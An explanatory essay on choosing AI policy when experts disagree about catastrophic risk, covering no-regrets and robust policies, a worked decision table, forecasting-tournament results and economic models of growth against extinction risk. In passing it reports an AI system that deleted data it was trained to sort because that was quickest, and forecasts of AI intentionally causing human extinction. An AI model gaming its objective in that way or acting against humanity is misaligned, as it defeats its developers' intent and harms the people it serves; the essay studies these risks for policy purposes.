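# No-regrets and robust decision-making for AI policy when experts disagree about risk

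## What is a no-regrets policy?

A no-regrets policy is a measure that turns out at least as well as doing nothing new, however an uncertain question is resolved. The phrase entered politics around 1990 in the debate over global warming, when governments had to make decisions about energy and forests before scientists could say how much the planet would warm. It has since spread to artificial intelligence (AI), where the uncertain question is whether the technology could cause a catastrophe, and informed people disagree widely about the answer.

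A government cannot avoid this disagreement, because waiting is also a choice. *Radical Optionality*, a work on AI governance, says that regulating too early, on thin information, may stifle useful products or lock in a poor design, while regulating too late may mean that the chance to govern has gone. Even a fairly narrow danger raises many open questions. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a US foreign-policy think tank, gives the example of AI helping someone make a chemical or biological weapon. An official would want to know which steps of the work AI makes easier, for which weapons and which kinds of people, by how much, and what safeguards would stop them.

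Asking for better evidence first does not solve the official's problem. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that too high a standard of proof leads governments to systematically neglect certain risks, and they cite the debates over tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985 as precedents. But too low a standard would justify restricting anything that somebody fears. A no-regrets policy seems to avoid this dispute, because a government can adopt a measure that is beneficial in every case without first settling the argument about risk.

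### The parts of a decision

Decision theory, the formal study of choice, breaks such a problem into options, states of the world, payoffs and beliefs. Options are the things the government could do. States, or worlds, are the ways things might be, and the government neither controls nor yet knows which one it is in. A payoff is a number for how good the result of a given option is in a given world. Beliefs are the probabilities that someone assigns to the worlds.

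A world should be described by something that the policy options don't affect, such as how hard advanced AI systems are to control. Someone who instead described a world as "a catastrophe happens" could conclude that rules are never worth having, because they are useless if the catastrophe comes and a waste if it doesn't. This reasoning, which would also rule out seat belts, fails because whether the catastrophe happens depends partly on the policy.

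The economists Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, give the standard notation. Write w(c, s) for the payoff of option c in state s. Option d weakly dominates option c if

w(d, s) ≥ w(c, s) in every state s, and w(d, s) > w(c, s) in at least one.

Almost all theorists agree that the first step in choosing is to discard every option that another option dominates. This step needs no probabilities, so people who disagree about the odds can take it together. Several options usually remain, each better than its rivals in some scenarios, and Dominitz and Manski hold that there is no single best way to choose among them.

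The regret of an option in a given world is how much worse it does there than the best available option, which is the one someone with full knowledge of that world could have chosen. In symbols, the regret of c in s is the largest w(d, s) over all available options d, minus w(c, s).

Deep uncertainty is a situation in which the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities of outcomes or the model linking actions to outcomes. A car insurer, by contrast, faces risk in the technical sense. It does not know which drivers will crash, but it can estimate roughly how many will from past claims. Dominitz and Manski use "deep uncertainty" for a decision maker who can list the possible states but puts no probabilities on them, and treat the term as a synonym of "ambiguity" and "Knightian uncertainty", after the economist Frank Knight. A government dealing with AI is in a slightly different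 position, because experts offer it many probabilities and it has no accepted way to choose between them. Dominitz and Manski call rival beliefs "dueling certitudes" when they are firm but lack a credible basis.

Governments have acted in such conditions before. With climate change, pandemics and genetic modification, policymakers have dealt with risks they could only estimate or guess at, according to Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security. Lawfare considers the current uncertainty about AI greater than in any of these areas. The vocabulary of no-regrets policy comes from climate policy.

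### How climate policy used the phrase

On 30 January 1989 James Baker, the new US Secretary of State, spoke to delegates from more than 40 countries at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. The Los Angeles Times' *40-Nation Environmental Panel* reported him as saying that the world should probably not wait until all the uncertainties were resolved. He also said that the first steps should be justified for reasons other than climate change. Hecht and Tirpak's *Framework Agreement on Climate Change*, a history by two officials of the US Environmental Protection Agency, quotes his examples: lower emissions of chlorofluorocarbons (the chemicals that damage the ozone layer), greater energy efficiency, and reforestation. Greater energy efficiency would reduce carbon dioxide emissions, and it would also reduce dependence on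 foreign oil even if warming proved mild.

President George H. W. Bush took the same position a year later, in a February 1990 speech to the IPCC. He described measures that "make sense on their own merits", including a revised Clean Air Act and a plan to plant a billion trees a year (George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, 1990). The label for this position had appeared in print by 1991, when White House Counsel C. Boyden Gray co-wrote *A "No Regrets" Environmental Policy* for the journal *Foreign Policy* (Gray and Rivkin, 1991).

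The "no regrets" slogan limited climate action as well as justifying some of it. Hecht and Tirpak list it among three principles that the United States brought to the talks on the 1992 climate convention, and they trace it to the scientific uncertainty of the time. Another principle was that any targets and timetables should be non-binding. A government that commits only to measures worth taking anyway has a reason to refuse any that are worth taking only if the danger is real. This limitation was clear from the start. On the day of Baker's speech, Bert Bolin, the IPCC's chairman, told the Los Angeles Times that energy efficiency would not be enough and that harder decisions about fossil fuels lay ahead. *U.S. Climate Change Policy in the 1980s* (Wampler, 2015), a study of declassified State Department papers, quotes officials warning in early 1989 that "the costs of inaction will be too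 high". The administration later retreated, which Wampler attributes to growing business opposition to strong measures.

People also disagreed about which measures were free. Hecht and Tirpak recall that in 1990 the president's economic advisers estimated that switching to cleaner energy would cost between $800 billion and $3.6 trillion through 2100. A year later, a research office of Congress reported that the country could cut its carbon dioxide emissions by around 30 per cent within 25 years at minimal cost. So the list of no-regrets measures also depended on an economic model.

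The IPCC's *No Regrets Options*, a passage in its Third Assessment Report of 2001, explains the dispute. It defines no-regrets options as ways of cutting emissions whose net cost is negative. By convention, this excludes the value of avoided climate damage, so the options must pay for themselves even if climate change does no harm. Such options can exist only if the economy is wasting resources. The most output an economy can produce at each level of emissions cuts can be drawn as a curve. An economy on the curve must give up output to cut emissions further, while one below it can increase both output and emissions cuts. Engineers who studied particular industries mostly assumed the economy was below the curve and found savings, while economists who modelled the whole economy assumed it was on the curve and found only costs. The IPCC adds that even where waste exists, a government needs a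 policy that removes it for less than the removal is worth.

The same doubt applies to AI. If safety testing paid for itself even without counting any reduction in danger, we would expect developers to be doing it already, unless a market failure prevented it. For example, a developer might bear the cost of a test while much of the benefit goes to customers and rivals. Anyone who calls a measure no-regrets in this sense needs to explain what the market failure is.

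### No-regrets, low-regret and robust

Climate researchers have used "no regrets" in two senses, which Siedenburg (2012) distinguishes in *No Regrets Options*. In work on cutting emissions (mitigation), a no-regrets option also yields net economic benefits. In work on preparing for a changed climate (adaptation), it yields net benefits whether or not the climate changes, and across a range of possible climates. The adaptation sense is closer to AI policy, and Coastal Wiki's *No-regret measures* defines it most strictly, requiring the benefits to exceed the costs under every plausible future.

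In the strict sense, a no-regrets policy is at least as good as doing nothing new in every world considered. If it is also better in at least one world, it weakly dominates doing nothing, and no belief about the probabilities could make doing nothing the better choice. This guarantee is weaker than the name suggests because it covers only the comparison with inaction. Regret in the technical sense compares a policy with the best alternative, and a strict no-regrets policy can have a great deal of it. For example, a free leaflet on flood safety harms nobody in any climate, but choosing it has high regret if the town needed a sea wall.

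A low-regret policy is one whose regret is small, though not zero, in every world considered. Practitioners usually use the term more loosely, to mean that the measure costs little. In the U.S. Climate Resilience Toolkit's *Water Utility Climate Adaptation and Resilience Planning*, a water company can justify a no-regrets measure without considering climate at all, whereas a low-regret measure is a small investment it makes because of climate change, and it loses little if the change does not come. A robust policy, by contrast, performs acceptably over a wide range of worlds or beliefs, though it may not be the best in any of them and may cost a lot in some.

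In practice, the labels "no-regrets" and "low-regrets" overlap. Martin (2023), in *Examples of ‘no-regret’, ‘low-regret’ and ‘win-win’ adaptation actions*, records that Britain's Adaptation Sub-Committee, a statutory adviser on climate, used a single definition for both. The UK Climate Impacts Programme (UKCIP), which advised organisations on adaptation, kept two lists, but Martin shows that it put similar measures on different ones. It listed avoiding building on flood plains as no-regrets and restricting development in flood-prone areas as low-regrets. *Adaptation in the UK* warns that its own use of "no-regrets" does not cover costs or trade-offs with other investments, which a finance ministry would ask about first.

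Building adaptive capacity, one entry on UKCIP's no-regrets list, matters especially for AI. UKCIP's *Identifying adaptation options* (2007) describes this as creating the information, organisations and rules that later action will need, and distinguishes it from the action itself. In AI policy, the counterparts are disclosure, incident reports, testing and expert staff, which may be called capacity measures. They let a government learn about AI and act later. Lawfare's *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside* argues for better public-sector pay and research into how to measure AI systems on the ground that both would help with dangers of any sort, present-day or speculative. This argument supports the measures' usefulness under many beliefs about risk, but it does not show that they cost nothing if the dangers never come, which a strict no-regrets claim would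 also require.

### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how these claims differ. A government chooses among four policies. Under "no new rules", it relies on existing law. Under "capacity measures", it requires disclosure and incident reports, pays for testing and hires experts, but forbids nothing. Under "licensing", developers need a permit for their most powerful systems. Under "pause", developers must stop developing more powerful systems.

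The government does not know which of three worlds it is in. In the benign world, advanced AI brings large gains and few harms that ordinary law cannot handle. In the manageable world, it causes serious harm that a prepared government can contain. In the severe world, it leads to catastrophe unless something restrains it. Payoffs range from 0 for the worst result in the table to 100 for the best, and they include everything people care about, from medical advances to lives lost. Two observers agree on these payoffs and disagree only about how likely each world is.

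| | Benign world | Manageable world | Severe world |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new rules | 100 | 60 | 0 |
| Capacity measures | 98 | 80 | 15 |
| Licensing | 80 | 85 | 40 |
| Pause | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| *Sceptic's probability* | 0.95 | 0.049 | 0.001 |
| *Concerned observer's probability* | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The pause scores 60 in every world because, once development stops, it no longer matters how dangerous the next systems would have been. Capacity measures help a lot in the manageable world, where a warning is often enough, but only a little in the severe world, where a government must also act on the warning. The observers assign the severe world probabilities of 0.001 and 0.2, a 200-fold difference.

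A policy's regret in each world is the best payoff in that world's column minus the policy's own payoff. The best payoff is 100 in the benign world (from no new rules), 85 in the manageable world (from licensing) and 60 in the severe world (from the pause).

| Regret | Benign world | Manageable world | Severe world |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new rules | 0 | 25 | 60 |
| Capacity measures | 2 | 5 | 45 |
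| Licensing | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Pause | 40 | 25 | 0 |

None of the four policies is dominated by another. Three of them are each the best in some world. Capacity measures are never the best, but they do better than no new rules in the manageable world and better than the other two policies in the benign world.

No alternative passes the strict no-regrets test either. In the benign world, licensing scores 20 points below no new rules and the pause scores 40 below. Capacity measures come closest, losing 2 points there for staff time and paperwork that a harmless technology did not need. They are low-regret in the toolkit's loose sense but not by the stricter definition, because their regret in the severe world is 45, where they leave the country far worse off than a pause would have. Which policies count as robust depends on the minimum acceptable score. At 40, licensing and the pause both qualify,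 while a minimum of 50 rules out licensing.

These verdicts depend on which worlds are in the table. Without the severe world, "no new rules" weakly dominates the pause, scoring 100 against 60 in the benign world and tying in the manageable one. Without the benign world, every alternative passes the strict test, even the pause, which ties with "no new rules" in the manageable world and beats it in the severe one. Dominitz and Manski point out more generally that listing too few states makes some options look dominated when they are not. In AI policy, people disagree about which states belong on the list. Someone who thinks catastrophe impossible and someone who thinks harmless AI impossible can each claim a no-regrets policy, and each will be right about their own table. The sceptic in the example still gives the severe world a probability of 0.001, so it stays in the table.

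When all three worlds are considered, every alternative to no new rules involves a trade-off. Capacity measures lose 2 points in the benign world but gain 20 in the manageable world and 15 in the severe one. Licensing loses 20 in the benign world but gains 25 in the manageable world and 40 in the severe one. The pause loses 40 in the benign world, gains nothing in the manageable world and gains 60 in the severe one. A method for choosing among these policies must specify how much loss in one world is acceptable for protection in another, and whether to use the probabilities, on which the two observers will not agree.

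## How far apart are the estimates of AI risk, and can they be used?

The probabilities in the worked example are invented, but real forecasters have given similar figures. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how well people predict events, had 22 people argue about AI for eight weeks. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports their final estimates of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The median sceptic's estimate was 0.12 per cent, and the median concerned participant's was 20 per cent, about 170 times as high.

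FRI picked the participants for their strong disagreement, so this gap doesn't represent the distance between two typical experts. A larger study from the year before gives a better idea of the usual spread.

### The 2022 tournament

FRI ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, with 169 participants. Some were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biology or other sources of danger. Others were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions over short periods. FRI rewarded participants for accuracy and for persuasive arguments.

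The median AI expert gave a 12 per cent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100 (the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years) and a 3 per cent chance that it would cause human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 2.13 per cent and 0.38 per cent, about a sixth and an eighth of the experts' figures. Experts gave higher figures than superforecasters for every source of extinction, but Rosenberg and colleagues note that the two groups differed far more on AI than on the other sources. For all causes of extinction together, FRI's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives medians of 6 per cent for domain experts and 1 per cent for superforecasters.

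Medians hide how much people disagreed within each group. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, report that a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by AI at 12 per cent or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25 per cent or less. Among superforecasters, the upper quartile was 1 per cent and the lower quartile was too close to zero to read off the chart. An expert at the upper quartile and a superforecaster at the lower quartile therefore differed by a factor of at least 100, even though nobody had selected them for disagreeing.

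Surveys reach more people than tournaments but require less of each participant. In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, Tokson (2024) reports that a majority of AI experts in one survey gave at least a 10 per cent chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or something equivalent. That is well above the tournament's medians. Narayanan and Kapoor distrust such surveys and mention that critics have faulted the best-known one, the AI Impacts Survey on Progress in AI, for non-response bias. If worried researchers are more likely to respond to such surveys, the results will overstate how worried the field is, and averaging many answers will not correct this.

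All these forecasts are several years old, and some of the tournament's short-range questions have since resolved. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) in 2025, scores 38 of them and finds that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. According to FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, language models scored much higher than participants had expected on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and superforecasters underestimated AI progress the most. Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*, a secondary source, reports that superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7 per cent to the AI results that occurred, compared with 24.6 per cent for domain experts.

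This is only a weak reason to trust the superforecasters' low estimates less, because someone can misjudge how fast AI improves and still be right that it will not kill everybody. The 2023 study suggests that the speed of progress before 2030 was not the two sides' main disagreement.

### Why eight weeks of argument changed so little

Critics of the tournament suspected that its participants had not talked enough, or had never heard a good case for the other side. FRI designed the 2023 study partly to test this. It recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, all of whom had put the chance of extinction by AI below 1 per cent in the tournament. It also recruited 11 concerned participants, mostly AI safety researchers, whom it expected to give more than 10 per cent. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, recommended many of the concerned group.

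The central question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or the world's annual output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years. Participants read background material and debated on a private forum. Every two weeks, they also held a video call with someone from the other side, and each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

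Over the two months, the sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. The debate caused little of even this small change. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. The team later published a peer-reviewed account, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025), in the journal *Risk Analysis*.

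Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the gap. In a closing survey, each group listed the other's best arguments much as that group did. The concerned participants knew that sceptics thought it very hard to kill everyone and saw little evidence for the theory. The sceptics knew that the concerned group thought nobody yet knew how to control very capable systems, and that competition would make developers careless.

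Disagreement about the next few years seems to explain little of the gap, so waiting may not settle it. The participants and researchers proposed about 250 questions that would resolve by 2030 and might shift people's estimates, and the participants forecast the answers to the 33 most promising. For a typical pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant, whose estimates were 22.7 percentage points apart, the answer to one of the best questions would close the gap by an expected 1.2 points, or about 5 per cent of it.

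Evidence may still be useful despite that result. Rosenberg and colleagues did not ask how people would respond to several surprises at once. The sceptics' low starting probability also limits how much they can expect to change their minds. A coherent person's probability today must equal the average of the probabilities they might hold later, weighted by how likely they are to hold each. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1 per cent can therefore expect at most a 10 per cent chance of moving to 1 per cent, because 10 per cent of 1 per cent is 0.1 per cent. The sceptics could still change their minds a great deal, even though they could not consistently expect to do so.

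More of the disagreement was about what would happen after 2030. FRI asked both groups about a range of outcomes, and the median answers show where the groups differed. A "bad outcome" here means that AI causes extinction, the loss of half the population, or a collapse in how people rate their own lives.

| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI surpasses people in over 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
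| AI causes extinction intentionally by 2100 | 0.02% | 12% |
| People use AI to cause extinction by 2100 | 0.03% | 0.5% |
| People's misuse of AI causes a large fall in well-being by 2100 | 4% | 2% |
| Bad outcome from AI before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| Bad outcome from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The groups agreed that very capable AI was coming, and the sceptics were slightly more worried about one kind of misuse. They disagreed most about whether AI systems would develop goals that led them to wipe out humanity, and about how soon. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic expected this in 2450. Sceptics thought that some important tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind software, and that societies might choose not to deploy the most powerful systems.

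The 1,000-year figures show that part of the 170-fold gap comes from the wording of the question. A person who expects serious harm in 2150, or a disaster from which humanity recovers, counts as a sceptic about existential catastrophe by 2100. When FRI asked instead about AI killing more than 60 per cent of people within five years, the medians were 1 and 32 per cent, a much smaller ratio but still a wide gap. The 1,000-year figures should not be taken as a hidden consensus, because they combine very different outcomes and forecasters have no record of accuracy over such periods.

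Rosenberg and colleagues trace the remaining disagreement to differences in worldview that extend beyond AI. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group from the observation that more intelligent species have often driven out less intelligent ones. Both groups reasoned that long chains of events are improbable, but the sceptics thought many separate things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out by 2100, while the concerned group thought many would have to go right for it to survive. Each group thought the other was making an extraordinary claim, and both agreed that such claims need extraordinary evidence.

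Neither side gave much weight to the other's authorities. The sceptics' views depended most on whether other superforecasters changed their minds, while the concerned group's views depended far more on whether researchers who work on controlling AI changed theirs. A government that waits for experts to agree might wait a very long time.

### The case against using the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not base policy on such estimates, though they don't object to forecasting extinction as an academic exercise. Their concern is legitimacy. A government that restricts what people may do owes them a justification, especially if the restriction burdens some people much more than others, as a ban on the open release of AI models would. A forecaster's estimate of 10 per cent is not a justification unless the forecaster can explain where the number came from. Narayanan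 and Kapoor argue that there are only three ways to explain it, and that none of them works for AI extinction risk.

A forecaster can reason from a reference class, a set of past cases treated as similar. A car insurer, for example, might use drivers of the same age in the same city. Choosing the class always takes some judgement, but for car accidents the choice might change the answer by only 20 per cent or so. People have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes for extinction by AI. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it.

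A forecaster can also reason from a theory. No human has ever seen an asteroid devastate the Earth, but scientists can estimate the chance of it because they have recorded thousands of small impacts, know how frequency falls with size, and can calculate how large an impact would darken the sky and ruin harvests. The future of AI depends on inventions and political decisions, and nobody has a comparable model of those.

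The remaining basis for an estimate is personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record does little to support a forecaster's judgement here, because it is almost no evidence of skill with rare events. In their thought experiment, forecaster F always reports the true probability of an event. Forecaster G does the same but never goes below 1 per cent, even for a one-in-a-million event. The two answer different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. An evaluator would need around a hundred million forecasts to be 95 per cent sure that F would score better than G under the logarithmic rule, which scores forecasters by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. Under the Brier score, which uses squared errors, the evaluator would need around a trillion.

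These numbers are so large because F and G differ only on questions whose true probability is below a floor ε, here 0.01, and even there they differ only slightly. F's average advantage per question is on the order of ε² under the logarithmic rule and ε³ under the Brier score. The number of forecasts needed to distinguish an advantage from luck grows with the inverse square of the advantage, so it scales as 1/ε⁴ under the logarithmic rule and 1/ε⁶ under the Brier score.

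These figures make the argument look stronger than it is, because they depend on F and G answering different questions. If both answer the same questions, luck on the ordinary ones affects them equally and cancels out. About 100,000 questions are then enough under the logarithmic rule. Only about 1,000 of these concern events with a true probability below 1 per cent, and an evaluator who could identify those in advance could ask them alone. A habit of overstating rare events is therefore hard to detect, but not impossible. A harder problem is that a forecaster who does well on a thousand other unlikely events might not do well on AI, which is the reference class problem again.

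Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic rule also encourages forecasters to guess high when unsure, because it imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who gives zero probability to something that then happens. The essay leaves aside reasons why estimates might be too low, because it holds that the people calling for restrictions are the ones who owe a justification. But a policymaker who wants to know the risk needs both kinds of reason. The 2025 results show that participants in the tournament underestimated AI progress, so nobody should assume that forecasters' mistakes always exaggerate the danger.

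The essay is also less cautious about its own prediction that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. As one reader commented beneath the essay, someone who thinks forecasts in this area are unreliable cannot be confident of this one either.

### Do precedents supply the numbers?

Tokson, a law professor, replied to the essay within weeks. Under the essay's standard of legitimacy, a state should not limit freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Tokson objects that this standard would invalidate a great many existing laws. He also argues that extinction by AI is less unprecedented than it looks, because its components have precedents even if the whole does not. The components he names are the development of AI more capable than humans, a failure to align it with human interests, and the extinction of a species displaced by a more capable one.

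He points to the rapid growth in what AI can do, and to games like chess and Go, where machines already outplay people, as evidence that such AI could be developed. His example of misalignment is a system that developers trained to sort data quickly, but which deleted the data because that was quickest. He cites invasive species as a precedent for extinction, along with humanity's own record, since other species now die out at 100 to 1,000 times the historical rate. He says a forecaster need only estimate each component and multiply the estimates.

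Multiplying is legitimate as long as each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened:

P(extinction) = P(capable AI) × P(misaligned, given capable AI) × P(extinction, given both).

But small differences at each step become large ones in the product. Suppose one person assigns 0.5 to each of three steps and another assigns 0.1. They differ by a factor of 5 on each step, which is not surprising for people looking at the same loose precedents, but their answers are 12.5 per cent and 0.1 per cent, which differ by a factor of 125. In practice, too, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith broke the risk into components and reached a figure above 10 per cent, while reviewers who used the same breakdown arrived at different probabilities, according to *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?*

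The precedents also don't settle the important probabilities. The high rate of extinction among other species shows that displacement can be fatal, but many species survive alongside humans, and it is unclear which species humanity would resemble. Estimates also depend on which probabilities are multiplied. Multiplying those of the steps needed for extinction tends to give a low estimate of the risk, while multiplying those of the steps needed for survival tends to give a high one, as happened with the two groups in FRI's study.

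Tokson is right on a narrower point. Narayanan and Kapoor compare a forecast of AI catastrophe to a forecast that aliens will land within ten years, and the comparison fails because AI systems exist, are improving and sometimes do things their developers did not intend. It is therefore unreasonable to treat the risk as zero. We cannot tell from these facts whether it is 0.1 per cent or 20 per cent, however, and on that question Narayanan and Kapoor have the stronger argument. Tokson calls the experts' 10 per cent a best guess. He thinks a best guess is enough for precautionary regulation, but that conclusion rests on a rule about worst cases rather than on the accuracy of the estimate.

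### What a government can use

How good an estimate must be depends on how it is used. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 paper on how the public debates extreme risks, argues that the bar for taking such a risk seriously should be low, and that even rough estimates from informed people can meet it. The bar is higher for multiplying a small probability by an enormous loss. *Fundamental physics, existential risks and human futures* (2025) argues that anyone who does this needs at least a trustworthy lower bound on the probability, and must check whether other speculative dangers would give equally large results. The AI estimates do not provide such a bound. Even among the sceptics in FRI's study, final estimates ranged from 0.0001 to 2 per cent, a 20,000-fold difference.

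Even an accurate forecast could not be used directly in a decision table. The worlds in the worked example describe how dangerous AI is, whatever the government does. A forecast of catastrophe by 2100 includes a guess about what governments will do, which is why some participants lowered theirs when politicians began to pay attention. A low number might mean that AI is easy to control, or that it is dangerous and the forecaster expects strict rules. If a government dropped the rules because of the second kind of forecast, the forecast would no longer hold. Policymakers need to know how much a given measure would change the risk, and there is even less evidence about that. A 2022 review of global dangers, *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse?*, found no estimates of the costs and benefits of reducing catastrophic risk from AI.

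The estimates can still define a range of beliefs under which a policy should perform acceptably. A range from about 0.1 to 20 per cent covers the final medians of both groups in the 2023 study, as well as the tournament's medians for extinction by AI. It is not a confidence interval, and the truth may lie outside it. Its ends depend on whom FRI invited, and some concerned participants gave estimates as high as 55 per cent. Averaging the ends into a single figure would discard the studies' main finding that well-informed people hold both views after hearing each other out.

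Narayanan and Kapoor take a similar position. They want policies that are compatible with a range of estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. The first condition is a robustness requirement, and the second is nearly the strict no-regrets test applied to the benign world.

People may disagree less about what to do than about the probability. Several of FRI's sceptics considered their own estimates alarming, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another thought that a 1 per cent chance of AI killing 60 per cent of humanity called for the same policy response as a 25 per cent chance. Whether that is right depends on the odds, the drawbacks of each policy and how much protection it offers.

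## What follows from weighing costs and benefits by probability?

The usual method in economics is to count each outcome in proportion to how likely it is. A policy's expected value is the average of its payoffs across the worlds, weighted by the worlds' probabilities. Writing p(s) for the probability of world s and w(c, s) for the payoff of policy c there,

EV(c) = Σ p(s) × w(c, s),

where the sum runs over every world. The rule is to choose the policy with the highest expected value. For the concerned observer in the worked example, capacity measures score 0.5 × 98 + 0.3 × 80 + 0.2 × 15 = 76. For the sceptic they score 0.95 × 98 + 0.049 × 80 + 0.001 × 15 = 97.0.

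| Expected value | Sceptic | Concerned observer | Arithmetic average of beliefs | Geometric average of beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new rules | 97.9 | 68.0 | 83.0 | 92.4 |
| Capacity measures | 97.0 | 76.0 | 86.5 | 93.9 |
| Licensing | 80.2 | 73.5 | 76.9 | 80.0 |
| Pause | 60.0 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 60.0 |

The sceptic prefers no new rules, though by less than a point. The concerned observer prefers capacity measures, with licensing close behind, and ranks the pause last despite giving the severe world a one-in-five chance. For this observer, the pause scores 9 expected points more than capacity measures in the severe world but 25 fewer across the other two.

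Phillips-Robins (2022) argues in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* that a government cannot avoid using probabilities, even ones nobody trusts, because every choice is a bet. Someone may refuse to put a number on the risk of catching a disease in a restaurant, but they still have to go in or stay at home. Phillips-Robins concludes that deep uncertainty is an incoherent idea in practical policymaking. This goes too far, because a choice only narrows down what someone might believe. If a government with these payoffs chooses no new rules instead of capacity measures, it acts as if 2 times the probability of the benign world exceeds 20 times that of the manageable world plus 15 times that of the severe one. Many sets of beliefs satisfy that inequality, and the government need not hold any particular one.

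### Averaging the experts

A government that hears both observers could average their probabilities for each world. The arithmetic mean, which is half the sum of the two probabilities, makes the severe world about 10 per cent likely. The geometric mean, which is the square root of their product, makes it about 1.4 per cent likely. The geometric means for the three worlds add up to only 82 per cent, so the table uses figures scaled up to total 100 per cent, which puts the severe world at 1.7 per cent. The medians from FRI's 2023 study, 0.12 and 20 per cent, show a similar gap, with an arithmetic mean of 10 per cent and a geometric mean of 1.5 per cent.

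The arithmetic mean suits a government that thinks the two observers are equally likely to be right. It is also convenient, because a policy's expected value under the averaged beliefs is the average of its expected values under the two observers' beliefs. Its weakness is that the higher estimate almost entirely determines the answer. If the sceptic's probability for the severe world fell a hundredfold, from 0.1 to 0.001 per cent, the mean would fall only from 10.05 to 10.0005 per cent.

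The geometric mean treats the step from 0.1 to 1 per cent as being as large as the step from 1 to 10. That is reasonable if people reach their estimates by multiplying several uncertain factors, because their errors then multiply too. If both observers learn the same fact and agree on how strongly it favours each world, the government also gets the same answer whether it averages their estimates before or after they update. But a single estimate of zero makes the geometric mean zero, whatever everyone else thinks, so one overconfident sceptic can cause the government to ignore the risk.

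Capacity measures come out ahead here under both means, by 3.5 points under the arithmetic and 1.5 under the geometric. The choice of mean would matter more for a measure that helps only in the severe world. Suppose such a measure lost 3 points in each of the other two worlds and gained 57 in the severe one. Its expected benefit would be positive only if the severe world were more than 5 per cent likely, so it would be worth adopting under the arithmetic mean but not under the geometric.

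The observers don't have to get equal weight either. With arithmetic averaging, capacity measures beat the other policies as long as the concerned observer gets more than about a tenth of the weight, so a government can reach that conclusion even if it is very unsure whom to believe.

### Growth against the risk of extinction

The Stanford economist Charles Jones has tried to derive payoffs from standard assumptions about how people value money and life. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (working paper 2023, journal version 2024), he considers a society that can use advanced AI to grow much faster but risks extinction by doing so.

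In his first model, running the AI for T years multiplies consumption per person by e^(gT), where g is the growth rate, and leaves a probability e^(−δT) that humanity survives, where δ is the yearly risk. Society should keep running the AI as long as

v(c) < g / δ.

Here v(c) is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. In the United States it is about 6, because a year of life is worth around $250,000 by the usual official estimates and average consumption is around $40,000. As people get richer, an extra dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so v(c) rises until it reaches g/δ, at which point society should stop.

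How fast v(c) rises depends on γ, the coefficient of risk aversion, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Jones assumes growth of 10 per cent a year and, for illustration, a yearly extinction risk of 1 per cent. If γ is 1, society should run the AI for 40 years, which would raise consumption 55-fold and carry a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, society should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57 per cent and a 4 per cent chance of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent, society should not start, because g/δ is then 5 and v(c) is already 6.

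The second model replaces the yearly risk with a single gamble. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and 1 per cent of people die each year. With AI, people either all die at once or enjoy faster growth and perhaps longer lives. Society should take the gamble if the probability of extinction is below

δ* = 1 − U(without AI) / U(with AI),

where U is total discounted well-being, and U(with AI) assumes that humanity survives.

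| Highest acceptable risk of extinction | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is above 1, well-being has an upper limit however much people consume, so even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk of extinction. Longer lives can justify a larger risk because they offset extinction risk directly, since both affect the chance of being alive. If AI halves the death rate, the acceptable risk at γ = 2 rises from about 5 to 29 per cent. In this model, the possibility that AI might cure cancer is therefore a stronger argument against a pause than the possibility that it might make everyone rich.

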